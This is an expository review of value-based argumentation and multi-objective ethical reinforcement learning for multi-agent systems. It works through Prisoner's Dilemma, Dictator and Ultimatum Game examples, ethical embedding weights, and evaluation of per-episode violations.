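According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation*, an objection to an argument fails if the audience prefers the value behind the argument to the value behind the objection. An audience is anyone with a particular ranking of values, including the agent itself. An objection that appeals to the same value as the argument therefore succeeds under every ranking, unless another argument defeats it.

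| α's argument | Objection | If α ranks equality first | If α ranks gain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, for equality | β may defect, which demotes α's gain | fails | succeeds |
| Cooperate, for equality | β may defect, which demotes equality | succeeds | succeeds |
| Cooperate, for gain | β may defect, which demotes α's gain | succeeds | succeeds |
| Defect, for gain | β may cooperate, which demotes equality | succeeds | fails |
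| Defect, for equality | β may cooperate, which demotes equality | succeeds | succeeds |

An α that ranks gain first defects. It needs no opinion about β, because defecting earns it 3 more points either way.

An α that ranks equality first can't choose between cooperating and defecting without a belief about what β will do. It can dismiss the worry that cooperating might lose it points, but not the worry that β might defect and make the outcome unequal. Defecting to match β has the same problem, because β might cooperate. If α accepts that β will cooperate, it cooperates, since the only remaining objection is that defecting would bring it 9 points instead of 6, and it ranks equality above gain. If α accepts that β will defect, it defects too.

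With some other values, α's choice doesn't depend on what β does. For example, if α ranks β's gain first, it cooperates either way, because β gets at least 6 points if α cooperates and at most 3 if α defects.

### Arguing for an action without predicting the other agent

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's earlier method, α answered the objection about β by working out how β sees the situation, what β believes, how β ranks its values, and what β assumes about α. Atkinson and Bench-Capon came to think that agents can rarely justify so many assumptions. People's behaviour in economic experiments varies widely between and within cultures, and agents that assume others are like themselves tend to do badly.

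*Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) argues for α's own action, rather than for a joint action that α can't bring about alone, by considering all the joint actions that include α's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, α's cooperation is certain to promote β's gain and may either promote or demote α's own. α can weigh these reasons without knowing β's values.

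When the reasons pull in different directions, the method turns to expected utility, the average worth of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. α first states how much each value is worth to it compared with its own money. The 2016 paper uses a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other. Payoffs count only as far as they differ from the guaranteed 1. Suppose α cares half as much about β's money as about its own, and β cooperates with probability p:

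expected utility of cooperating = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

expected utility of defecting = 3.5p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3.5p

Cooperating and defecting are equally good for α when p, the probability that β cooperates, is 2/3. α should cooperate if p is lower and defect if it is higher, because cooperating is the better choice only when β defects. If β defects, cooperating lowers α's own payoff by 1 and raises β's by 4, which is worth 2 to α. If β cooperates, it lowers α's own payoff by 2 and raises β's by only 3, which is worth 1.5 to α.

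The crossover disappears with the payoffs used elsewhere in this example (6, 3, 9 and 0), because cooperating lowers α's payoff by 3 and raises β's by 6 whatever β does. α should cooperate whenever it gives β's points more than half the weight of its own. If α cares about equality instead, β's behaviour matters again, but in the opposite direction. If α weights equality and its own gain equally on Montes and Sierra's scales, it should cooperate only if p is above 2/3.

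| What α values | Payoffs | When α should cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Own money, and β's at half weight | 3, 1, 5, 0 | p below 2/3 |
| Own money, and β's at more than half weight | 6, 3, 9, 0 | whatever p is |
| Equality and own gain, equally | 6, 3, 9, 0 | p above 2/3 |

Learning that β is trustworthy could therefore make one well-meaning agent start cooperating and another stop.

### Turning the calculation back into arguments

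In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, the longer journal version, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a calculation like this to produce three new kinds of argument, although it could also replace the arguments altogether. The first is that an action is better than the alternative whatever the others do. The second is that it is better for some range of probabilities. The third is that its expected utility is always positive, which is a weaker reason because an alternative could be better still.

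They illustrate the arguments with a discussion between White, who favours defecting, and Black, who favours cooperating. White begins by counting only the player's own money, so defecting is always better. Black replies that the other player's money deserves half as much weight, which makes cooperating better if p is below 0.67. White answers that half is too much, and that with a weight of a quarter, defecting is better again. Black keeps the weight at a half and restores the case for cooperating by adding a new value, guilt at exploiting someone who cooperated.

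Suppose money is the only concern in the 3, 1, 5, 0 game. Defecting is then best for every p if β's money has less than a quarter of the weight of α's, and cooperating is best for every p if it has more than two thirds. White and Black need to discuss how β will behave only if the weight is between these two values.

The method avoids assumptions about β's values, but α is still uncertain about β and needs at least a rough idea of p between those limits. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest using evidence such as experimental results or the fact that β is a relative or teammate. They point out that a close relationship may also be a reason to give β's money more weight.

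The calculation is also less exact when an action can have more than two outcomes. The agent considers only the outcome it wants and the worst alternative, which gives a lower bound on expected utility. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of the desired outcome, worth 4. Otherwise, it nearly always leads to an outcome worth 3, but very rarely to one worth −4. The lower bound is 0, although the true expected utility is close to 3.5. An agent that compares lower bounds would therefore prefer a safe action worth 1. This caution might be sensible when the probabilities are unknown, but an ordinary expected-utility calculation would use them if they were available.

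### Comparing the arguments with human behaviour

The Dictator Game tests the ranking of values on its own, because only one player makes a choice. The dictator divides a sum of money, and the other player has to take whatever the dictator gives. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2008), in *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*, consider five ways to divide 100 units and five values: the dictator's money, the other player's money, giving, equality, and image, which suffers if the dictator keeps everything. More money is always better, but any gift is enough to satisfy the value of giving. If dictators prefer their own money to the other player's, only three divisions survive all the objections:

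| Dictator keeps | Ranking that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 100 | Own money above everything else |
| 70 | Giving or image above own money, and own money above equality |
| 50 | Equality above own money and giving |

These divisions resemble the ones people choose. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues (1994), dictators had $10 to divide. About 79% gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. But the agreement on $3 depends on which divisions the researchers included, which makes it less impressive. If they had included a 90/10 division, it would have defeated 70/30, because it satisfies giving just as well and leaves the dictator with more money. The rankings also don't predict how many people will choose each division.

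The approach has more success with framing, the effect of how experimenters present a choice. Dictators are less generous when they may take money that the other player already has. A theory that scores only final outcomes can't explain this, because the possible outcomes are the same. The diagram instead attaches values to the steps between states. If the other player starts with all 100 units, leaving them 30 doesn't count as giving, and taking 70 promotes equality because it makes the division more equal. Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that a utility function could produce the same result if it also scored steps.

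The Ultimatum Game adds a second decision. A proposer offers part of a sum, and the other player accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. But Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) reviewed 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers.

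Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe proposers by the weights they give to six values, which are the money and contentment of each of the two players, generosity, and equality. They compare the resulting choices with data that Joseph Henrich and colleagues collected from small-scale societies. An offer counts as "low" if it is below 35% of the sum and "fair" if it is from 35% up to half.

| Society | Values with a positive weight | Offer according to the model | Most common real offer |
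|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara | generosity 1, own money 0.3 | equal | 50% |
| Orma | responder's contentment 1, own money 0.3 | equal | 50% |
| Machiguenga | own money 0.3 | low | under 25% |
| Ache | own money 1, generosity 1, other's money 0.8, equality 0.5 | equal | 50% |
| Hadza | own money 1, other's money 0.8, equality 0.5 | equal if the chance of acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one |
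| Gnau and Au | own contentment 1, own money 0.5 | fair if the chance of acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | Gnau 40%, Au 30% |

Among the Hadza, the same values lead to different offers when the proposer expects different responses. Responders in the large camp rejected 80% of low offers, and those in the small camp rejected 31%. The best offer under the model is therefore an equal one in the large camp and a low one in the small camp, which matches what the researchers observed.

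The Gnau fit the model less well than Atkinson and Bench-Capon claim. Gnau responders rejected 40% of offers, so the chance of acceptance was about 0.6. Above the crossover of 0.4, the model should recommend a low offer, but the usual Gnau offer was fair. The account could still be right if Gnau proposers expected low offers to be accepted much less often than offers in general. The Lamelara don't fit exactly either, since their average offer was 58% and the model recommends an equal one.

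A more serious weakness is that Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights themselves, from ethnographic descriptions in the same study that reported the offers. They admit that the profiles reflect their own opinions, and propose measuring people's values with a questionnaire before they play. Until someone does this, the table shows only that plausible weights can reproduce the behaviour, which is much easier than predicting it. A growing literature outside this tradition does suggest that moral preferences influence behaviour in the Dictator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025).

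### What the arguments add, and what they cost

The main advantage of this approach is that people can inspect a decision and dispute a particular part of it. Someone who disagrees with α can challenge a label, add a value, change the ranking or question the prediction about β, and then see whether the decision changes. Readers can check the published arguments in the same way. At one point in the White and Black example, Atkinson and Bench-Capon write that any weight above 0.2 for the other player's money makes cooperating better for some p, but redoing the sum gives a limit of 0.25.

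With a ranking, people also don't have to put all their values on one numerical scale. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2008) argue that people are bad at attaching numbers to their aspirations and often discover what they prefer only by thinking through the options. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also think some harms are too serious to risk for a small benefit, however unlikely they are.

Only the version that uses rankings has this advantage. The 2016 method expresses every value as a multiple of the agent's own money, which is the kind of common scale they had criticised. But the + and − used with rankings don't record amounts, so an α that ranks equality first would refuse a million extra points if they created a gap of one point. Designers have to choose between numbers that people may not be able to supply and a ranking that may be far too rigid.

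Somebody also has to build the diagram by hand, including its states, actions and labels. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching 1,024 for ten agents with two actions each. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply that α can group joint actions that include the same action by α and lead to the same result. If only the number of cooperators matters, each of α's actions has ten possible results instead of 512, because zero to nine of the other agents may cooperate.

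Grouping doesn't make the probabilities easier to find. Suppose each responder in an Ultimatum Game independently accepts a fair offer with probability 5/6. With five responders, the chance of acceptance is about 96% if a majority decides, but 40% if all must agree. Neither figure holds if the responders influence one another.

Oren's later *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* adds obligations, prohibitions and permissions to the same kind of diagram, so an agent can also consider whether an action breaks a norm. *Satisfaction in Negotiation by Structured Values and Propositions* (2025) models negotiation in which agents give up points that matter less to their values in return for points that matter more. The agents can agree on what to do while disagreeing about values, so a group may not need a combined value system for every decision.

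This tradition has made little use of learning. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner treat value-based reasoning as a top-down method, in which designers write the reasoning in logic, rather than a bottom-up method that learns behaviour from data. They prefer the top-down method because people can trace its decisions and because language models reason unreliably. The second reason will weaken as models improve, but the first will still hold.

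Their systematic review of 57 articles finds less agreement than the shared vocabulary suggests. Many authors never define "value". Those who do mostly treat values as abstract principles that guide behaviour, and those who cite Schwartz often use only some of his ten values, which ignores the relations between them. It is also often unclear whether an agent plans towards a goal or just chooses each step to suit its values. The difference matters in a repeated game, where an agent may have to accept a poor round to get a better result later.

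The field is also small. Bench-Capon wrote or co-wrote eight of the 57 articles, and Atkinson five. Terms from argumentation theory are more common in abstracts before 2015, while "value alignment" and "stakeholder" are more recent. Morgan and Wyner suggest that researchers may be moving away from agents that reason about values and towards systems whose outward behaviour fits those values.

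## Training agents on several rewards at once

Through reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to act in line with a value without reasoning explicitly about it. The agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to raise its expected return. If the only reward is for the task, the agent learns only the task. Designers can add one or more ethical rewards, but then they must decide how the agent should learn from rewards that favour different actions.

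### A task reward and an ethical reward

Suppose α receives its usual points in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a task reward, and an ethical reward of −1 whenever it defects. Each joint action then gives α a vector, with the task reward first:

| | β cooperates | β defects |
|---|---|---|
| **α cooperates** | (6, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **α defects** | (9, −1) | (3, −1) |

An ordinary learning algorithm can't use these vectors, because it must pick the larger of two returns and neither vector may be larger in every part. For example, if β cooperates, α gets more points by defecting but a better ethical reward by cooperating. One way to compare the vectors is scalarisation, which turns each into a single number, usually by a weighted sum. Another is lexicographic order, which ranks actions by ethical return and uses points only to break ties.

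A weighted sum works only if the ethical weight is large enough. With a weight of 1, exploiting β scores 9 − 1 = 8 and cooperating scores 6, so α still learns to defect. Designers used to adjust such weights by hand. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) introduced a single-agent method in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* that calculates a weight and guarantees the agent will learn to behave ethically. They call it ethical embedding because it builds the ethical reward into the single reward that the agent learns from.

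### Calculating a large enough weight

The designer first specifies the ethical reward, which combines penalties for breaking moral requirements with bonuses for praiseworthy actions. A policy counts as ethical only if it does as well as possible on both parts, so good deeds can't make up for violations. A program then finds the ethical policy with the highest task return. In a single round of the example, that policy is to cooperate.

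Finally, the program compares this policy with every rival that does worse ethically. The ethical policy beats a rival if

weight > (task return the rival gains) ÷ (ethical return the rival loses)

The weight must be large enough to beat all the rivals. Since a finite game has a finite number of deterministic policies, such a weight always exists if there is an ethical policy at all. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only rival is defection. It gains 3 points whatever β does and loses 1 ethical point, so any weight above 3 makes cooperation the best choice. With a weight of 4 for both agents, the table becomes:

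| | β cooperates | β defects |
|---|---|---|
| **α cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **α defects** | 5, 0 | −1, −1 |

Cooperating now earns α 6 instead of 5 if β cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if β defects. This removes the dilemma, although neither agent's reward includes what the other receives. A weight of 400 would also work, but the method searches for the smallest sufficient weight because an agent with too large a weight may ignore its task completely while it learns.

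### Several agents that learn together

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the method to groups. Each agent keeps its own task reward, while the ethical reward for an action is the same whichever agent performs it.

Their main theorem assumes that each agent has a policy that, whatever the other agents do, earns the best possible ethical return and is the best of the ethical policies for the agent's own task. Some weight then makes these policies dominant, which means that each agent does best by following its own policy regardless of the others. An agent can learn a dominant policy without predicting the others' behaviour, so it avoids the problem that α had when it valued equality and had to guess what β would do.

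To find the weight, the program takes each agent in turn, keeps the others fixed to their ethical policies, and calculates the weight that agent needs. It then uses the largest of these weights. This shortcut requires a second assumption, that an agent is hardest to motivate when everyone else already behaves ethically. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind cases like a child drowning in a shallow pond, where one rescuer is enough, so a passer-by has the least reason to help when someone else is already doing so.

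The second assumption holds in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gains 3 points. It can fail over ten rounds if agents remember earlier rounds. Suppose β defects until α defects once, then always cooperates. If α always cooperates, it gets 0 points. If α defects in the first round and then cooperates, it gets 3 + 9 × 6 = 57 points but loses 1 ethical point. A weight of 4 is enough to keep α cooperating with a partner that always cooperates, but cooperation is dominant over ten rounds only if the weight is above 57. Few partners would behave like β, but a guarantee that holds whatever the others do has to cover them.

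### A gathering game with a donation box

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two agents pick apples on a grid of 12 cells. Apples grow in three of the cells, and each of these cells, when empty, has a 5% chance per step of producing a new apple. Each agent needs ten apples to survive, but the second agent is more efficient and gets the apple whenever both reach for the same one. Agents can also put apples in a donation box and take them out.

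An agent's task reward is +1 for each apple it picks, −1 for each step it has fewer than ten apples, and −1 for each apple it donates. Its ethical reward, which represents beneficence, is +0.7 for donating an apple it doesn't need when the donation box has room, and −1 for taking an apple from the box when the agent already has ten.

If an agent considered only the current step, it would donate at any weight above 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. Taking the whole game into account, the program calculated that with a five-apple box the less efficient agent needs a weight of 2.6 and the other 1.6, so it used 2.6 for both. The agents then learned separately over 60,000 episodes. These are the averages from 50 test games of 400 steps:

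| Box capacity | Ethical weight | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Apples in box | Both survive | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, no ethical reward | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

Inequality here is the difference between the two agents' apple counts divided by their total. Without the ethical reward, the less efficient agent died in 60% of the games. With it, the efficient agent first secured its own survival and then donated its surplus, and both agents survived in every game.

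The larger boxes make the agents more equal but not richer. Both agents end up with fewer apples with the largest box than with the smallest, because nearly 15 apples are left in the box at the end. The agents get the ethical reward for donating whether or not anyone needs the apples, so they keep filling the box after both are safe.

### A larger game without the guarantee

The exact calculation is practical only for small games. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) also argue that its assumptions rarely hold in realistic environments, where agents see only part of their surroundings and the best policy usually depends on what others do. They repeatedly train neural networks instead, but this loses the exact calculation's guarantee.

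The new process trains the agents once with an ethical weight of 10 and once with a weight of 0. For each agent, it finds the weight at which the two results are worth the same. It takes the largest of these weights and adds a small margin. It then trains the agents again with the new weight and repeats the calculation until they behave as they did with a weight of 10.

The test used five agents on a 16 × 32 map. Each agent could see only a 9 × 9 area and needed 15 apples. One of the two efficient agents had a task return of −164.65 and an ethical return of 15.33 when the ethical weight was 10, and returns of −125.33 and −0.28 when it was 0. The task return plus the weighted ethical return is the same in both cases at a weight of about 2.5, so the next test used 2.6. All five agents survived in every test game at 2.6 and in none at 0. In 1,000 games, no agent took apples from the box when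 it already had enough. The efficient agents also had better task returns at 2.6 than at 10, which fits the argument for using the smallest sufficient weight.

The process would be much slower in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It compares the result when everyone behaves ethically with the result when nobody does, but the dilemma arises because one agent gains by defecting alone. Mutual cooperation gives α (6, 0) and mutual defection gives (3, −1), so α prefers mutual cooperation at any weight and the calculation never gives a higher weight. The process would raise the weight only by its margin after each training run. With a margin of 0.1, it would need about thirty runs to raise the weight above 3.

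### Equilibria between agents with vector rewards

Both methods turn the vector into a single number before the agents learn. The agents could instead keep their objectives separate, in a multi-objective Markov game. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic lights at two neighbouring junctions. Each controller is rewarded for letting many cars through and for treating its queues fairly. Cars that leave one junction join a queue at the other, so whether a controller can let more cars through without being less fair depends on what its neighbour does.

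Lin and colleagues look for a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can change its own policy alone to improve one of its objectives without worsening another. They prove that every finite game of this kind has one if agents can randomise. Combining each agent's objectives into a weighted sum, with any positive weights, gives an ordinary game that has a Nash equilibrium. This is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could improve one objective without worsening another could also raise its weighted sum, and no agent can do that at a Nash equilibrium.

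They also prove the converse, that every Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for some positive weights. When the other agents' policies stay fixed, the average returns one agent can reach form a shape with flat faces and corners. At any point of this shape where the agent can't improve one objective without worsening another, some set of positive weights makes that point optimal. Ordinary algorithms can therefore find all the equilibria of a multi-objective game, one set of weights at a time.

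With the vectors above, all four joint actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma are Pareto-Nash equilibria. Whatever β does, α gains 3 points and loses 1 ethical point by defecting, so neither action is better on both objectives. The same is true for β. Even mutual defection is an equilibrium, although both agents would have more points and a better ethical return if both cooperated. The "Pareto" in "Pareto-Nash" refers to the objectives of one agent, not to the interests of the group.

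The choice between the four depends entirely on the weights. If designers fix them in advance, the agents have one ordinary game to learn. If the weights may change later, for example between rush hour and midnight, Lin and colleagues have the agents explore first, with a shared reward for visiting situations they know little about. The agents can then use what they have learned to calculate an approximate equilibrium for any weights. This equilibrium satisfies a slightly weaker condition, that no agent can improve all its objectives at once by more than a small margin.

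In both cases, the number of episodes that Lin and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of the game's length. Fixing the weights therefore simplifies the problem without slowing this growth. Both results also assume that a program can solve each ordinary game exactly, which can take far too long with many agents.

### Weights or a strict ranking

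Ethical embedding uses a weight to get the behaviour that a strict ranking would produce, but the two methods can produce different behaviour when the rewards change. Suppose the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 9 points to 11. Defecting now gains 5 points, so an agent that keeps learning with a weight of 4 will start to defect, while an agent that ranks the ethical reward first will still cooperate. The designer has to recalculate the weight whenever the gain from defecting grows.

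Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues still prefer weighting the rewards, because the designer of an environment can control its rewards but may not control how the agents learn. They also gave the agents in the gathering game an algorithm that ranked the rewards strictly. With the ethical reward first, both agents survived, although the efficient one ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. With the task first, the less efficient agent did not survive. An agent's owner could choose to put the task first, whereas with a large enough weight on the ethical reward, even an agent that only maximises its total reward does best by behaving ethically.

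A strict ranking is as rigid here as in value-based argument, and a learning agent may give up task return to avoid an ethical loss that is only an error in its estimates. Some algorithms therefore allow slack, letting an agent give up a small part of the higher objective to do better on the lower one. The designer then has to choose the amount of slack, which is the kind of choice that a strict ranking avoids.

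With more than two objectives, the weights needed to imitate a ranking can grow quickly. Suppose the rule against lying ranks above the rule against defecting, and a defection has a weight of 4. If one lie could prevent ten defections, a lie needs a weight above 40. If a more serious violation could prevent ten lies, it needs a weight above 400. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that large weights can make neural network training unstable.

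*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends ethical embedding to several values for a single agent. In its example, a self-driving car balances safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own task), and learns different behaviour when the order of the values changes. The work doesn't yet cover several agents with several values, which Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also leave for later.

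### Morality chains for individuals and teams

A morality chain is an ordered list of norms in which each norm takes strict priority over those below it. MoralityGym, a set of test environments by Simon Rosen and colleagues, measures whether an agent satisfies higher norms before pursuing lower ones. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (Rosen, 2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning methods can have difficulty satisfying strict moral hierarchies even when the task itself is straightforward. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the ranking, but the paper's summary of the result includes no scores to show how often or how badly the methods failed.

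The tests concern single agents, and Rosen proposes to extend the chains to whole teams. In his example, robots at a disaster site have to put out fires and evacuate casualties, but must never harm a human and should limit damage to property. The norms would apply to the team's joint behaviour, and the task would come last in the ranking. Much of the proposal is still unfinished:

| Part of the proposal | Status |
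|---|---|
| Morality chains and MoralityGym for single agents | published |
| Teams that apply what they have learned to new tasks without further training | published |
| A separate task for each agent, built from simple goals with AND, OR and NOT | in progress |
| Weights that guarantee a strict ranking of norms | in progress |
| Team Morality Chains and a MoralityGym for teams | planned |
| One system that combines the tasks with the team's norms | planned |

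Nobody has yet shown that a team trained this way follows its norms. Rosen wants to measure the team's task performance by the sum of the agents' returns. If every agent also learned from that sum, there would be no conflict of interest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A norm on joint behaviour also raises the question of which agent should have acted differently, which doesn't arise with a single agent. If two robots together block an exit and someone is hurt, a penalty for the whole team doesn't identify which robot should have moved.

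### Good averages and bad episodes

All these methods score a policy by its average return, which can hide how violations are distributed. Suppose one agent defects once in every ten-round game. Another cooperates throughout nine games out of ten and defects in every round of the tenth. If their partners always cooperate, both agents average one defection and 63 points per game, so any weighted sum of these averages is the same for both. But the second agent's partner gets nothing in the game where the agent always defects.

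Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that averages are the wrong measure when good conduct in one episode can't undo harm in another. Their alternative scores each episode separately before taking the average. Roughly, the score is

score of an episode = task return − charge × violations, if the violations are within a budget

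score of an episode = − charge × violations, if they exceed it

Under this rule, an agent that goes over the budget loses all credit for its task in that episode and can't make up for it in other episodes. With a budget of one, the agent that defects once per game keeps its full credit, and the other loses everything it earned in the bad game. To train an agent on such a score, Singh and colleagues show the agent its running totals and reward each step by how much the score changed.

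They compared this method with three others in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. The first subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation and sometimes ends the episode after one or more violations. The second learns from a weighted sum, with five ethical weights tested. The third adjusts the penalty during training until the average number of violations falls to a chosen limit. The study took 183 training runs of a billion steps each, three for each setting.

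In the main test, killing a harmless creature counted as a violation. An agent with no ethical reward had a mean return of 37.1 and killed at least one such creature in 95% of episodes. Reducing kills to almost none cost every method about 5 or 6 points of return. On average return and average violations, the methods looked the same. The differences appeared when Singh and colleagues counted kills in each of about 2,400 episodes per method:

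| Training method | Mean return | Kills per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill in each episode | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit of 0.5 kills on average | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, ethical weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because those agents have nearly the same return and kill rate. The per-episode budget does slightly better.

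The weighted agent looks much worse partly because its weight was too low. Each kill carried an ethical penalty of 10, which a weight of 0.1 reduced to 1 point, while Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill added about 2.5 points of return. By the earlier formula, the weight would have to be above 0.25 for the penalty to outweigh that gain. The agent also killed nearly twice as often on average, so the problem showed in its average as well as in its bad episodes.

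A second test, which limited how much wood the agent could harvest, showed a larger difference. At a similar return, 10% of episodes had more than one violation under the per-episode budget, compared with 55% under the average limit. This result is less certain because one of the training runs collapsed. In a third test, which penalised attacks on distant enemies, even the agent without an ethical reward almost never broke the rule, so the test couldn't show a difference between the methods.

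The objection therefore matters most when a designer tolerates some violations or can't prevent them all. If the average is close to zero, few violations are left to concentrate in bad episodes. In the Craftax test, a simple penalty reduced the share of episodes with any kills to about 1%. Ethical embedding aims for no avoidable violations, so it is less vulnerable to the problem than a method that accepts some violations for a better task return.

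Singh and colleagues trained only single agents. In a group, a designer who monitors only the average can also prefer an outcome that is worse for some members. Without the ethical reward, the two agents in the gathering game averaged 21.5 apples, more than twice what each needed to survive, but one of them usually died. With the five-apple box, the average fell to about 18 and both survived.

### When the ethical reward is wrong

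Ethical embedding guarantees only that agents will maximise the ethical reward they receive. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that their method can't check whether the reward is correct, and that agents would pursue a malicious reward just the same. They want an ethics expert to oversee the design. Suppose α and β are again two companies that "cooperate" by keeping prices high. A penalty for defection would then train them to overcharge their customers, and a larger weight would make them do it more reliably.

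A well-meant reward can also contain a loophole, as in the gathering game. An agent with ten apples can take an apple from the box, which loses it 1 ethical point, and put it back, which earns 0.7. Each round trip loses 0.3 points, so the agents have no reason to make one. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues claim that the bonus for donating could be any positive number, and give 2.34 as an example. With that bonus, each round trip would earn 1.34 points, and if ethical points had a large enough weight, an agent would move the same apple back and forth for the rest of the game.

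The claim depends on a theorem that assumes some policy does best on bonuses and penalties at the same time. No policy is best at both in this game, because moving apples back and forth earns the most bonuses and never moving them that way avoids the most penalties. The main guarantee depends on the same assumption, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover the game either. The agents behaved well in the experiment because the bonus was smaller than the penalty.

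Errors can also come from the program that detects violations. In the Craftax test on distant enemies, shooting back at a faraway archer counts as an unprovoked attack because the rule measures distance instead of threat. The program also misses a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's place within the same step. A stronger incentive to avoid recorded violations doesn't help with violations the program misses.

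Rewards learned from comparisons, like those of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, can also be wrong where the comparisons give no evidence. Singh and colleagues fitted a neural network to comparisons that their own rule had generated. Attacking a distant enemy counted as a violation, and no episode in the data contained more than one such attack. The fitted score correctly ranked episodes without violations above the rest, but at one level of task return it gave −21.9 to an episode with three violations and −26.2 to an episode with one. An agent that had already attacked one distant enemy could therefore raise its score by attacking two more.

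## Agents that care about one another's outcomes

In the gathering game, agents received ethical rewards for particular actions, such as donating an apple. A designer can instead make an agent's reward depend on what the other agents receive. The designer then doesn't have to list the helpful actions in advance, because the agent can learn which of its actions help.

### Mixing an agent's own payoff with another's

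The simplest version gives α a weighted mix of the two payoffs:

reward = (1 − k) × own payoff + k × other's payoff

α is selfish when k is 0, counts both payoffs equally when k is 1/2, and cares only about β's payoff when k is 1. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes 3 points from α and gives β 6, so it changes α's reward by −3(1 − k) + 6k, or 9k − 3. This change is positive when k is above 1/3, which is the same as the earlier condition that β's points have more than half the weight of α's own.

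| Joint action | α's reward, k = 0 | k = 1/3 | k = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When k is above the threshold, α doesn't have to predict what β will do. The threshold depends on the game. If an agent gives up c to cooperate and the other agent gains b, the threshold is c ÷ (b + c). It also depends on the size of the group when k applies to the average payoff of the others. Suppose α belongs to a group of five and can give up 3 points to give one other agent 6. The average for the other four rises by only 1.5, so α helps only if k is above 2/3.

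To use the mix, α must know β's payoffs in units that it can compare with its own. If β reports twice its real payoffs, α believes that cooperating gives β 12 points, so α cooperates whenever k is above 1/5.

A selfish partner causes a more serious problem. An α with k = ½ keeps cooperating with a β that always defects, and after ten rounds β has 90 points and α has none. α has still chosen well by its own measure, which scores cooperating at 4.5 per round and defecting at only 3.

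### Penalties for being behind and being ahead

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different formula in 1999 to explain why people in experiments often reject unequal outcomes. For two agents, it is:

reward = own payoff − a × (amount by which the agent is behind) − b × (amount by which it is ahead)

In a larger group, the formula averages the gaps over all the other agents. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes *a* as a simple model of envy and *b* as a simple model of guilt.

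The agents get equal payoffs when both cooperate or both defect, so α still gets 6 from mutual cooperation and 3 from mutual defection. Exploiting β now gives α 9 − 9b. If β cooperates, α does best by cooperating when b is above 1/3, because 6 is then more than 9 − 9b. If β defects, α gets −9a by cooperating, which is never better than the 3 it gets by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both stable when both agents have b above 1/3.

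α now needs a belief about β again. With b = ½ and no envy, it should cooperate if β cooperates with a probability above 2/3. With a = 1, the probability must be above 8/9, because α would suffer more if β exploited it. Envy thus makes cooperation harder to start in this game. It can help in games where agents are able to punish one another.

### Envy and guilt in groups of five

Hughes and colleagues tested both penalties with groups of five learning agents in two grid worlds, where each apple an agent collects is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area stripped bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

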